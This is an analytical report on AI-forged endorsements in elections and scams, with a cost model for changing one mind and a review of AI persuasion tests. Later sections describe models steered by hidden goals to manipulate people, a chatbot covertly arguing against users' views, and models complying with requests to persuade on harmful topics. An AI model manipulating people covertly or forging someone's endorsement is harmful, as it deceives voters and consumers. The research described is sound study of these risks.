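On 18 August 2024, Donald Trump shared several images on his platform Truth Social. One showed Taylor Swift dressed as Uncle Sam, with text asking people to vote for Trump, and others showed young women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts. Trump added, "I accept!" AP's *Trump’s post of fake Taylor Swift endorsement* reports that one of the images carried a small satire label. *Fake it off*, by DFRLab, a group that studies online disinformation, traced the images to two accounts on X, one of which had labelled its post as satire. Trump's post presented that account's joke to a much larger audience as an apparent endorsement.

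On 10 September, after a presidential debate, Swift endorsed Kamala Harris. She wrote that the fake images had "conjured up my fears around AI" and convinced her that she needed to be open about how she planned to vote. By her own account, the forgery helped prompt a real endorsement of the opposing candidate. Experiments with forged clips don't measure this effect, because the real endorser never sees the clip.

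Swift's explanation doesn't prove that the images caused her to endorse Harris. She had supported Joe Biden in 2020 and had accused Trump of stoking white supremacy, so she might well have endorsed Harris anyway. The images may have influenced only what she wrote or when she wrote it.

DFRLab also counted more than 1.28 million social media posts that mentioned both Trump and Swift between 15 August and 16 September. Posts peaked after Trump shared the images, and the peak was much larger after Swift replied with her own endorsement. The largest peak came after Trump posted that he hated her. These counts include posts from people who mocked or corrected the images as well as from people who believed them.

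Swift's real endorsement came with a reminder about voter registration, and more than 406,000 people visited the government's registration website within 24 hours. This figure measures behaviour, but the debate took place the same evening and may have prompted some of the visits.

Swift was one of many celebrities whose support people invented that year. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, launched a database of election misinformation in August 2024. CNN's Marshall Cohen, in *Fake celebrity endorsements become latest weapon in misinformation wars*, reported that the database held more than 550 examples, about a tenth of which were fake endorsements or fake snubs. Posts about four people, including Bruce Springsteen and Michelle Obama, had at least 10 million views. Chopra (2024), in *Taylor Swift endorsing Trump is only one election fake*, reported that the group had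 listed 70 posts with fake endorsements or snubs by late September.

Not all of the 70 posts are synthetic endorsements. Some show a celebrity rejecting a candidate, such as a doctored photograph of Springsteen in a "Keep America Trumpless" shirt. Others rely on ordinary photo editing or an invented quotation, such as Morgan Freeman's supposed praise for a second Trump term. Peter Adams of the News Literacy Project said at the time that AI was less common in political disinformation than people had feared, and that older methods were cheaper and just as effective. PolitiFact concluded that misrepresented and staged images still dominated misinformation in 2024.

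### Taiwan, Indonesia and India

On the day of Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state posted audio in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics company Foxconn, seemed to endorse a candidate. Gou had run as an independent and withdrawn two months earlier, and he had made no such endorsement. Microsoft's threat analysts, who described the case that April, suspected that AI had produced the voice. YouTube removed the recording before it reached many people.

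The choice of speaker fits the information account of endorsements. Gou's former supporters had lost their candidate and might have welcomed his advice on whom to support instead. But because so few people heard the recording, the case is evidence about exposure, not persuasion.

In Indonesia and India, supporters openly used AI likenesses of dead leaders. Before Indonesia's election in February 2024, a deputy chairman of the Golkar party posted an AI-made video in which Suharto appeared to urge people to vote for the party's candidates. Suharto, who died in 2008, had ruled the country as a dictator through Golkar for three decades. In India, an AI likeness of Muthuvel Karunanidhi, who had led the DMK party in Tamil Nadu and died in 2018, praised his son M. K. Stalin, the state's chief minister at the time.

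These endorsements are synthetic because neither man gave them, and neither could deny them. Almost everyone in the audience would have known that the speaker was dead, so the videos couldn't work by convincing people that he had just made a new judgement. If they persuaded anyone, it was probably through loyalty or affection. The experiment in which people disliked deepfakes of the dead speaking for causes may not apply to these videos, since its participants had no long attachment to the people shown.

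### The American midterms of 2026

AI became far more common in political advertising two years later. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, has repeatedly counted advertisements made at least partly with AI. The figures for May and September come from its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The later figures appear in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) and Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

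| Count published in 2026 | Advertisements with AI material | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | $137 million |
| November | – | $187 million |

The group had found less than $50,000 in such spending for the whole 2024 election cycle. The money in the table was spent on showing the advertisements, not on making them with AI, and the AI material can be as minor as a handshake that replaces stock footage. The totals are also too low, because researchers found the advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing, and only 27 percent of those in the October count had a disclaimer, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

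None of these counts separates endorsements from attacks. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) summarizes a New York Times analysis that found AI versions of real politicians in nearly half of the advertisements. So at most about 110 of the 220 could contain a forged endorsement by a politician, and the true number is probably far smaller. In June, Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that campaigns used AI "almost exclusively" in attack ads. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) described advertisements from six races in October, all of which attacked an opponent. The legal complaints in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) also concern attacks, including a video in which a Wisconsin Democrat seems to promise as much corruption as possible. Journalists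 tend to choose the most outrageous examples, so finding the exact share of endorsements would require classifying all 220 advertisements.

Some of the attacks resemble endorsements. The Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania ran an advertisement in which a forged Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor, praises "big, beautiful data centers". The aim was to make Shapiro unpopular rather than to promote data centers. An Oklahoma group spent more than $200,000 on a television advertisement that showed the Democratic candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes the New York Times on Republicans' use of AI to put opponents beside Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

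Clinton says nothing in the picture, but viewers could still infer that she approved of the candidate. The advertisers evidently expected voters who dislike her to turn against the candidate. American advertisers may therefore fake ties to disliked figures more often than they fake support from liked ones.

One case late in the campaign did involve forged praise. On 23 October, the campaign of Daniel Wong, the Republican interim head of Fort Bend County in Texas, posted an AI-generated video in which Black supporters thanked him for jobs, food and help with their bills. Pedler (2026), in *Texas Republican judge faces backlash over AI endorsement video*, reported that viewers soon noticed visual distortions and similar-sounding voices. One speaker wore a hat with Wong's name misspelled. The campaign took the video down and said that a Black Democrat who supported Wong had made and submitted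 it.

It is disputed whether the people shown in the video had consented, and so whether it was a synthetic endorsement. Wong's opponent, Dexter McCoy, accused the campaign of stealing ordinary people's faces. Wong's spokesman said the video's creator had told him that the people shown were real supporters who had consented, which would make the video closer to a licensed likeness. Pedler notes that Newsweek had not verified this. Either way, the speakers were not famous, so the video could rely only on viewers' trust in members of their own group, as the South African advertisements with invented Black and Coloured speakers did.

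Campaigns may prefer forged attacks to forged endorsements because the victim of an attack is already an opponent, whereas a forged endorsement can turn a popular outsider into one, as may have happened with Swift. Voters' disapproval doesn't explain the preference. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he never said, and campaigns made such videos anyway.

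Counting advertisements is also a poor way to find forged endorsements. The Macri, Swift and Gou forgeries were all ordinary posts, so the Wesleyan count would have missed them. Forging an endorsement suits an anonymous account better than a campaign that has to put its name on its advertisements, because the anonymous account has no reputation to lose if the supposed endorser objects.

### Which cases get recorded

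Researchers who collect cases depend heavily on what other people have already noticed. For Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, researchers searched Meta's and Google's advertising libraries by eye for a small "digitally created" label, because the exported data didn't include it. They collected 71 examples of AI use, many of which had already received national news coverage.

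The Abundance Institute's *Part V* found that fact-checkers had addressed every generative-AI incident in its tracker of media coverage of the 2024 election. The report interpreted this as a sign that the press and public questioned AI content rather than simply accepting it. But the tracker could not include forgeries that nobody recognised, because the news would not have reported them as forgeries. The finding would therefore be much the same whether fact-checkers caught nearly all forgeries or only the most famous ones.

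Suppose forgers release 100 endorsements. Eighty reach almost nobody, fifteen spread widely until fact-checkers expose them, and five persuade members of a few local chat groups but go unnoticed elsewhere. A database built from news reports will contain only the fifteen. Because it omits the eighty that failed, its users will overestimate the reach of a typical forgery. They will also conclude that no forgery goes undetected, since the five that did are missing.

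A total of 10 million views is also weak evidence of how many people believed a forgery, because its audience can keep growing long after it has stopped deceiving anyone. Many people who saw the picture of Swift dressed as Uncle Sam saw it in an article or post explaining that it was fake, so for them it was news about Trump and AI rather than an endorsement.

### Investment and health scams

Fraud leaves better records because victims eventually notice that their money is gone, while a voter who believed a forged endorsement may never find out. Payments also show that victims acted on the deception, often with large sums. Americans reported losing $5.7 billion to investment scams in 2024, out of $12.5 billion lost to fraud of all kinds, according to the Federal Trade Commission. These totals cover every method of deception and don't show how much of the money was lost in scams that used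 forged celebrity endorsements. They also omit losses that victims were too embarrassed to report.

In March 2025 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, the Guardian and other media used leaked files to report that staff at a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, had taken about $35 million from more than 6,000 people since 2022. Some victims had first responded to online advertisements that used deepfake videos or invented news stories in which well-known people, such as the British consumer journalist Martin Lewis, seemed to recommend an investment. Lewis has spent years warning people about scams, so his name would have been especially reassuring.

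People who responded to the advertisement left their phone numbers, and callers then spent weeks or months winning their trust and persuading them to send more money. The $35 million total therefore reflects the callers' skilled persuasion as well as the forgery, and it includes victims who came through other advertisements. Nobody can calculate how often the forgery worked, because the number of people who saw Lewis's face and scrolled past is unknown.

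Health scams are harder to trace. In 2024 the medical journal BMJ reported that deepfakes of British television doctors, including Hilary Jones, were promoting supposed remedies for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Someone who buys a useless remedy may lose only a small sum and never realise that the doctor didn't recommend it, so the purchase will seldom appear in fraud statistics, even if the buyer stops taking a medicine that works.

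## What it costs to change one mind with a forged endorsement

A fraudulent seller can make a profit even if only one viewer in 10,000 sends money. A candidate needs enough votes to change a result, so forging an endorsement is worthwhile only if each extra vote is cheap. The cost of persuading one person is the cost of a view divided by the chance that a view leads to a lasting change of mind:

C = (F/N + m) / (q × [b × e + (1 − b) × e₀] × d)

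- F is the cost of making the forgery, and N is the number of views.
- m is the cost of distribution per view.
- q is the share of viewers who pay attention.
- b is the share of those viewers who believe the endorsement is real.
- e is the effect on believers and e₀ is the effect on everyone else who pays attention.
- d is the share of the effect that lasts until the person votes.

In an example with made-up numbers, a forger spends $100 on a clip and 2 cents a view to show it 100,000 times, for a total of $2,100. Half of the viewers pay attention, and half of those believe it. The clip raises support by 2 percentage points among believers and has no effect on the others, and 30 percent of the gain lasts. The campaign therefore gains 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 150 lasting supporters on average, at a cost of $14 each.

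An AI model that made the clip free to produce would lower this forger's cost of changing one mind by 67 cents, to $13.33, because nearly all the money goes on showing the clip to people.

### Small audiences and free sharing

The saving per person persuaded is much larger when the audience is small. Suppose the forger imitates a priest known and trusted only by the 500 voters of one small town, and the other inputs stay the same. If the clip costs $2,000 to make, perhaps because it needs a skilled impersonator and an editor, the cost per person persuaded is $2,680. If the clip costs $1, the cost per person persuaded is about $15.

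One such clip persuades fewer than one person on average. But a forger could make a clip for each of 200 towns, using a different local figure each time. Together, the clips would reach 100,000 people and persuade 150 of them, as the single mass campaign did. They would cost $402,000 at the old production price and $2,200 at the new one. Cheaper generation therefore makes it affordable to forge endorsements from hundreds of local figures, though it adds little to what a forger can do with one famous person.

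Local forgeries might also be harder to catch. People who have rarely heard a speaker can't easily tell that a voice is wrong, and Justin Jones of Utah Valley University warned that fact-checking in local elections is "often minimal", TechBuzz News reported. But people in a small town can simply ask the priest. The forger also has to find out whom each town trusts and what that person would plausibly say. An hour of this work per town, valued at $20, would raise the cost per persuaded person from $15 to about $41. No experiment has compared forgeries of local figures with forgeries of celebrities, so the argument is based on costs alone.

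Production costs also matter when other people spread the clip for free, as they did with the forged endorsements attributed to Mauricio Macri and Taylor Swift. With m at zero and 100,000 views, each persuaded person in the illustration costs $13.33 if the clip costs $2,000 and less than a cent if it costs $1. But nobody can order 100,000 free views, and most forgeries reach few people, so a forger who relies on free sharing may need to make many clips. If only one clip in fifty spreads, the forger has to pay for all fifty, which comes to $667 per persuaded person at $2,000 a clip and 33 cents at $1 a clip.

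### Production and distribution prices

Speech is now very cheap to generate. In November 2026, the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs charged 4 to 8 cents per 1,000 characters of text, or roughly a minute of speech. Google Cloud charged $6 to $9 per million audio tokens, its billing units for sound. At 25 tokens a second, the rate in Google's price list for developers, a minute costs about one cent and will cost about two when a promotional discount ends in January 2027.

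Video costs more. Google's Veo 3.1 costs between 5 and 60 cents a second with sound, depending on the version and resolution, so a 30-second clip costs between $1.50 and $18. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs roughly 7 cents a second, or about $2.10 for 30 seconds. Its previous version costs about 10 cents a second, the same price as in OpenAI's *Sora 2* listing before the company shut the service down in September 2026.

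These prices are for any speech or video, and a service may refuse to imitate a public figure. They also leave out the forger's time and the cost of failed clips. The Utah Valley researchers made their forged speakers in a weekend with free or inexpensive software on an old laptop, according to TechBuzz News. Sixteen hours of work at $25 an hour would cost $400, far more than any of the fees above.

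The best figures on distribution costs come from COMPETE's *Streaming & Digital price trends to know for 2026* (2026). COMPETE buys advertising for Democratic campaigns and ran 111 of them in 2025. It paid an average of $16 per 1,000 video views on Facebook and Instagram, where individual campaigns ranged from $12 to $65, and $20.50 on YouTube. Clients pay another 15 to 40 percent in fees. A view therefore costs about 2 cents, with a realistic range of 1.2 to 9.1 cents. Some of COMPETE's cheapest campaigns were in less competitive local races, so small audiences may be cheaper to reach.

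An older case of borrowed trust falls within this range. Fortune (2022) reported that partisan websites posing as local newspapers in American battleground states spent about $3.94 million on Facebook and Instagram ads. The ads appeared in people's feeds more than 115 million times, so each view cost at most 3.4 cents.

All these prices are per view, and one person may see the same advertisement several times. YouTube showed the Trump vaccine advertisement about twice to each person it reached. If the second view adds nothing, the cost per persuaded person doubles.

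### Low, middle and high estimates

The other inputs are harder to find. Chen and colleagues asked experts how much of a survey effect would remain in a real advertisement. The estimates use the lowest, median and highest answers for attention, though those answers cover more than attention.

In these studies, belief in the fakes ranged from 28 to 59 percent. Groh and colleagues' participants failed to recognise 28 percent of cloned presidential speeches, a false Elizabeth Warren scandal deceived 42 percent of viewers, and 59 percent of Utah Valley viewers called a deepfake real.

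The effect on people who believe the forgery has to be estimated from genuine endorsements. In the student experiment on library books, Swift's name raised agreement by 1 point and lowered disagreement by 7, so the limits here are 1 and 7 points. The middle value of 2 points is a guess. The estimate of Winfrey's effect on the 2008 primaries is unsuitable because it already accounts for people who never heard of her endorsement or ignored it, and multiplying it by q would adjust for them twice.

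A clip released on the eve of a vote might still have its full effect when people vote. In Tappin and Hewitt's experiment, about half of the effect of party cues remained after three days. Chen and colleagues found that about 40 percent of their video's effect remained after five weeks. A denial that removed half of that would leave about 20 percent of the original effect.

The table assumes 100,000 views and no backlash. With every input at its middle value, persuading one person costs $37.50. The last two columns show the cost when one input changes and the others stay at their middle values.

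| Input | Low-cost value | Middle value | High-cost value | Cost with low-cost value | Cost with high-cost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production (F) | $2 | $100 | $2,000 | $36 | $71 |
| Distribution per view (m) | 1.2 cents | 2 cents | 9.1 cents | $23 | $164 |
| Attention (q) | 60% | 14% | 1% | $9 | $525 |
| Belief (b) | 60% | 40% | 30% | $25 | $50 |
| Effect on believers (e) | 7 points | 2 points | 1 point | $11 | $75 |
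| Share that lasts (d) | 100% | 50% | 20% | $19 | $94 |

Attention affects the cost of changing one mind by far the most. The estimate ranges from $9 to $525 across the experts' differing views of attention, while a thousandfold difference in the price of production only doubles it. More convincing deepfakes would help a forger somewhat more than cheaper ones, but even a clip that deceived everyone would only lower the middle estimate from $37.50 to $15.

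The cost per persuaded person ranges from 48 cents, if every input takes its low-cost value, to $18,500, if every input takes its high-cost value. Neither extreme is likely, partly because the inputs depend on one another. For example, an unexpected endorsement should have a larger effect on people who believe it, but fewer people will believe it. Still, the range is too wide to say yet whether forging endorsements is a cheap way to win votes or a waste of money.

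### Backlash, removal and denial

The middle estimate assumes that people who recognise the forgery ignore it, but they may instead turn against the candidate. If support among them falls by half a point, the cost per persuaded person rises from $37.50 to $60. If it falls by one point, the cost rises to $150. If it falls by more than about 1.3 points, the forgery loses the candidate more supporters than it gains, and spending more on distribution increases the loss. No study has measured this reaction to a forged endorsement, so the true drop could be above or below that threshold.

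Removing a forged clip early raises the forger's cost per persuaded person, but only slightly if the clip was cheap to make. Suppose a platform takes the clip down after 10,000 of the planned 100,000 views, and the forger pays only for views that took place. A $100 clip then costs $54 per persuaded person instead of $37.50, because the production cost is spread over fewer views. A $2,000 clip costs $393 instead of $71, while a $2 clip still costs about $36. Removal therefore deters forgers less as production gets cheaper, but it still limits how many people the forgery persuades, which matters more to the public than the forger's costs do.

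A denial like the one in the earlier example, which reached 60 percent of viewers and removed 80 percent of the effect on them, would raise the middle estimate to $72. Unlike a removal, a denial can also reach people who never saw the forgery. The middle campaign gains only 56 supporters from 100,000 views, so an angry reply from the endorser would cancel the gain if it moved 56 people the other way. A celebrity with millions of followers could easily move that many, as Swift may have done when she endorsed Kamala Harris. A small-town priest probably couldn't, though he would also have fewer people to correct.

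### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

In a similar estimate, Chen and colleagues put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign advertising. Their two experiments didn't find chatbots more persuasive, so persuasiveness doesn't explain the difference.

The first was the experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, in which 5,198 Americans either watched the teacher's video, watched an unrelated video or talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot and the teacher were about equally persuasive at first, and after five weeks the chatbot's effect was 0.21 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's was 0.20. It made no difference whether the chatbot presented itself as a human or an AI.

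The second experiment, with 5,267 people, used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms, and the minimum wage (the messages argued against raising it). The advertisements and the chatbot persuaded about the same share of people, but the advertisements moved average opinion slightly more, by 0.06 points.

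The team spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot. The advertisements led to 55 conversations at $3.63 each, and running the chatbot added about 5 cents per conversation. The team assumed that each conversation would have the same lasting effect as in the first experiment, about 5 percentage points, so changing one mind would cost an estimated $74 ($3.68 divided by 0.05). Offering people $1 to take part lowered the estimate to $53, and recruiting them on Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money, lowered it to $48.

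Exposure makes up an even larger share of these costs than it does for a forged endorsement. The AI accounts for 5 cents of the $3.68, so a free model would lower the cost per persuaded voter only from $74 to $73. People also have to agree to a conversation, but of the 8,253 who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. A forged endorsement can appear in someone's feed without their agreement.

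The $100 figure for advertising is much less certain. Chen and colleagues took the practitioners' price of $50 per 1,000 views and assumed that only 1 percent of the lasting 5-point effect would survive outside the survey. They did not reduce the chatbots' effect in the same way, though they noticed that people on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those recruited through Facebook and Instagram. If just over 2 percent of the advertising effect survives, advertisements are cheaper than even the cheapest chatbot. At 14 percent, the experts' median estimate, persuading a voter costs about $7.

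The cost per persuaded voter also depends on the price of a view. COMPETE paid $45 to $55 per 1,000 views for reserved space on YouTube, but only $20 to $30 for unskippable 30-second advertisements bought at auction. At the auction prices, advertising costs $40 to $60 per persuaded voter even if only 1 percent of its effect survives, about the same as a chatbot. However, the 5-point effect comes from a three-minute video that the team chose because it had worked well before, and a typical campaign advertisement may have a smaller effect.

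Advertising is also easier to expand. Chen and colleagues cite YouTube's estimate that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which on their assumptions would yield about 21,000 votes. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes. COMPETE's *General Election Price Trends and Tech Updates* (August 2026) reported that streaming services could now show each targeted voter more advertising than in earlier campaigns.

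On the same assumptions, a forged endorsement appears much less cost-effective than a good advertisement. If each view costs 2 cents and 14 percent of the effect survives, the teacher's video would cost about $3 per persuaded voter, compared with $37.50 for the forgery. The video had a lasting effect of 5 points, while the middle estimate for the forgery implies only 0.4 points among people who pay attention. The comparison favors the video because it concerned a tuition policy, and most people hold firmer views on candidates. The "votes" in Chen and colleagues' estimate are also people who came to support a policy, since the team didn't observe how anyone voted.

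### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may persuade better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against human persuaders in live conversations about British policy. The AI was more persuasive, even though the humans had time to prepare and the best of the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000. If a new model had twice the lasting effect of the one Chen and colleagues tested, and conversations cost the same to arrange, persuading one voter would cost $24 to $37.

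*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. At Chen and colleagues' recruitment prices, each extra signature would cost at most about $24 to $37. But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, so neither attitude change nor petition signing is a reliable guide to votes.

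A chatbot that people already use would avoid the cost of recruiting them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on a universal basic income for eight weeks. Exposure was almost free, but participants hadn't chosen to discuss the subject. Their opinions moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a 95 percent interval whose lower bound was zero. A single openly persuasive conversation had about ten times as much effect. Even so, a company that controlled a popular chatbot could covertly persuade many people at very little cost per person.

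These results are weak evidence about forged endorsements, because there the model makes a clip instead of holding a conversation. Newer models could still lower the cost by making clips more believable or by preparing hundreds of local ones. They would do less to make people pay attention, which is the input that matters most.

### Why a one-dollar vaccination is not a one-dollar vote

Trump's vaccine advertisement may have produced one vaccination per dollar spent, though the true effect could have been zero. If that estimate is right, every 1,000 views led to about 9 vaccinations. The middle estimate for a forged endorsement is about 0.6 persuaded people per 1,000 views, or one sixteenth as many.

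Part of the gap exists because the supposed endorser can deny a forgery, whereas Trump really had recommended the vaccine and had no reason to deny it. A vaccination also can't be undone if the person later changes her mind, but a voter has to stay persuaded until she votes, and the other side can try to win her back before then.

A vote should be easier to get than a vaccination in one respect, because someone already going to the polls only has to mark a different box, while getting vaccinated takes an appointment and may make them feel ill for a day. But most voters in a presidential election have a settled preference, and the vaccine advertisement may have worked mainly on people who had been putting off a decision.

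Vaccinations and votes also differ in value. Each vaccination protects someone, wherever that person lives, but an extra vote matters only if the contest is close, although a voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two. The advertisement led to an estimated gain of about 103 vaccinations per county. The same number of extra votes would change the result of very few elections, but could easily decide a town council contest.

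## How AI models are tested for persuasion now

The harm from a forged endorsement depends on how many viewers it convinces and how much it changes their beliefs, and a better AI model could affect both. Developers and outside researchers test models for persuasion mostly in two ways. They have a model talk to people and measure whether those people change their minds, or they ask a model for harmful content and record whether it refuses.

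### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, which covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

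- Under explicit steering, participants chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to choose the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- Under non-explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- In the control condition, participants read information cards that favoured one option.

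Afterwards, participants gave their opinions again and faced two choices that seemed to have real consequences. One was whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see a financial adviser, and the other was whether to give up money. In the American policy study, they could give some or all of a $3 bonus to a non-profit that shared their view. Participants learned only at the end that the non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

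The table shows where the people who talked to Gemini differed significantly from those who read the cards.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held their original view more strongly | Both AI groups higher | Both AI groups higher, explicit steering highest | Non-explicit steering lower |
| Changed sides | Both AI groups higher | Both AI groups higher | Explicit steering higher |
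| Committed in principle | Both AI groups higher | No difference | No difference |
| Committed money | No difference | Both AI groups higher | No difference |

The cards were one-sided too, so these results measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not the AI's whole effect. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may be because these cards presented their claims as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards cited analysts and the policy cards summarised search results. The reviews were invented, so the control condition in the health studies also used fabricated testimonials, though they were attributed to people with no reputation. The topics differ in too many other ways to show how much the testimonials mattered.

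Another AI model searched the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of Gemini's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. But the two groups' opinions and choices on policy did not differ significantly. Akbulut and colleagues concluded that how often a model uses manipulative cues (propensity) does not consistently predict how much it influences people (efficacy).

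The studies could have missed a moderate difference. If participants were split evenly across topics, each policy group had about 1,100 people. Perhaps half of them could have changed sides, since the rest already leaned the model's way or were neutral. With about 550 such people per group, the studies would reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points, but not one of 3 or 4.

Some cues may also have made the model less persuasive. People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned other groups or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have turned to fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

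The list of cues largely leaves out endorsements. It covers appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning others, inducing doubt about one's surroundings, inducing doubt about one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Pressure to conform overlaps with social proof, in which people follow what others seem to be doing, but false authority is not on the list. If Gemini had falsely told someone that a famous economist backed a policy, the search would not have counted the claim as a separate cue. Even if the claim had changed the person's opinion, the researchers could not have separated its effect from the effect of the rest of what Gemini wrote.

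Akbulut and colleagues also exclude the use of a model to make deceptive content, which is how a forger would use it. They studied only text. King (2026) of DeepMind announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company would next investigate audio, video and images.

The results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. Results for forged endorsements would probably vary even more, because a figure trusted in one country may be unknown in another.

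### Chatbots against expert persuaders

According to Akbulut and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's persuasiveness depended more on the amount of factual information in its responses than on the model's size or whether it tailored its arguments to the listener.

The same group's *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. In its main experiments, people discussed a British policy by text and rated their agreement before and after. Compared with a chat about something non-political, a conversation with an ordinary person raised agreement by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale. Professional canvassers raised it by 6.9 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the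 policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from making many claims, about 37 checkable factual ones per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to about the length and speed of a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at spotting false claims.

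A forged endorsement may claim only that a trusted person approves of something. A new model could therefore be much more persuasive in conversation because it supplies more facts, while its forged endorsements are no more persuasive than an older model's. Conversely, a model that imitates voices perfectly might be unpersuasive in conversation.

Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the results do not depend on people's willingness to take advice from something they know is an AI. But the human persuaders were all strangers to them. According to the study, AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, who are the people a forger would imitate.

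The researchers also measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The AI's effect on policy views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An evaluation that measures opinions only at the end of a conversation will therefore greatly overstate a model's long-term influence, though a forged endorsement released the night before a vote could still influence the result with a short-lived effect.

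In the universal basic income experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, a chatbot's covert arguments had far less effect than one openly persuasive conversation. This is little reason to expect a forged endorsement to fail, because the chatbot hid its purpose, whereas a forged endorsement usually makes clear what people are being asked to support and is false about who is speaking.

### Willingness to persuade

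Experiments with people are slow, and researchers can't ethically try to talk participants into terrorism. The Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation, which the research organisation FAR.AI released in August 2025, avoids these problems by measuring only a model's propensity to attempt persuasion. It instructs the model to persuade someone of a statement and records whether the model tries. The statements range from harmless claims, such as that cake is better than pie, to incitement to serious crimes.

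In the first results, the leading models attempted persuasion on nearly all controversial topics and conspiracy theories. Even the most cautious model tried about a quarter of the time on clearly harmful topics. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the clearly harmful topics and refused 15 to 20 percent of requests that involved conspiracy theories or undermining human control. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted persuasion on only 35 percent of the clearly harmful topics.

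A single rate can be misleading. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on harmful topics was about 90 percent at one reasoning-length setting and about 25 percent at another, while changing this setting made no difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Rates also rose and fell sharply from one Gemini release to the next, so results for models from late 2025 are a poor guide to their successors.

Kowal and colleagues also dispute Google's interpretation of an earlier manipulation test. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than earlier models but found no evidence that it succeeded more often. The odds that a participant changed sides were more than twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 20 percent had changed sides with the older model, doubled odds would mean about 33 percent with the newer one. But the margins of error were so wide that the difference was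 not statistically significant. Kowal and colleagues argue that the most likely explanation is that the newer model is more persuasive. This is a reasonable reading of the best estimate, but data this imprecise are also compatible with little or no change. If companies treat such results as reassuring, they have an incentive to run small studies.

The Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation would probably miss a forged endorsement because it sorts requests by topic. Most forged endorsements support something legal and ordinary, such as a mayoral candidate or a face cream, and a model does nothing wrong by arguing for either. The harm comes from attributing the argument to someone who never made it. A model could refuse every request to promote violence and still write a bishop's fake endorsement of any candidate.

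### Fake election images

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested chatbots and image generators between February and August 2026. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to false claims about American elections, such as that voting machines are rigged. All six chatbots disputed every conspiracy theory, even under repeated questioning. However, one response in three contained a factual error, a finding the host quotes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with the study's co-author Lawrence Norden.

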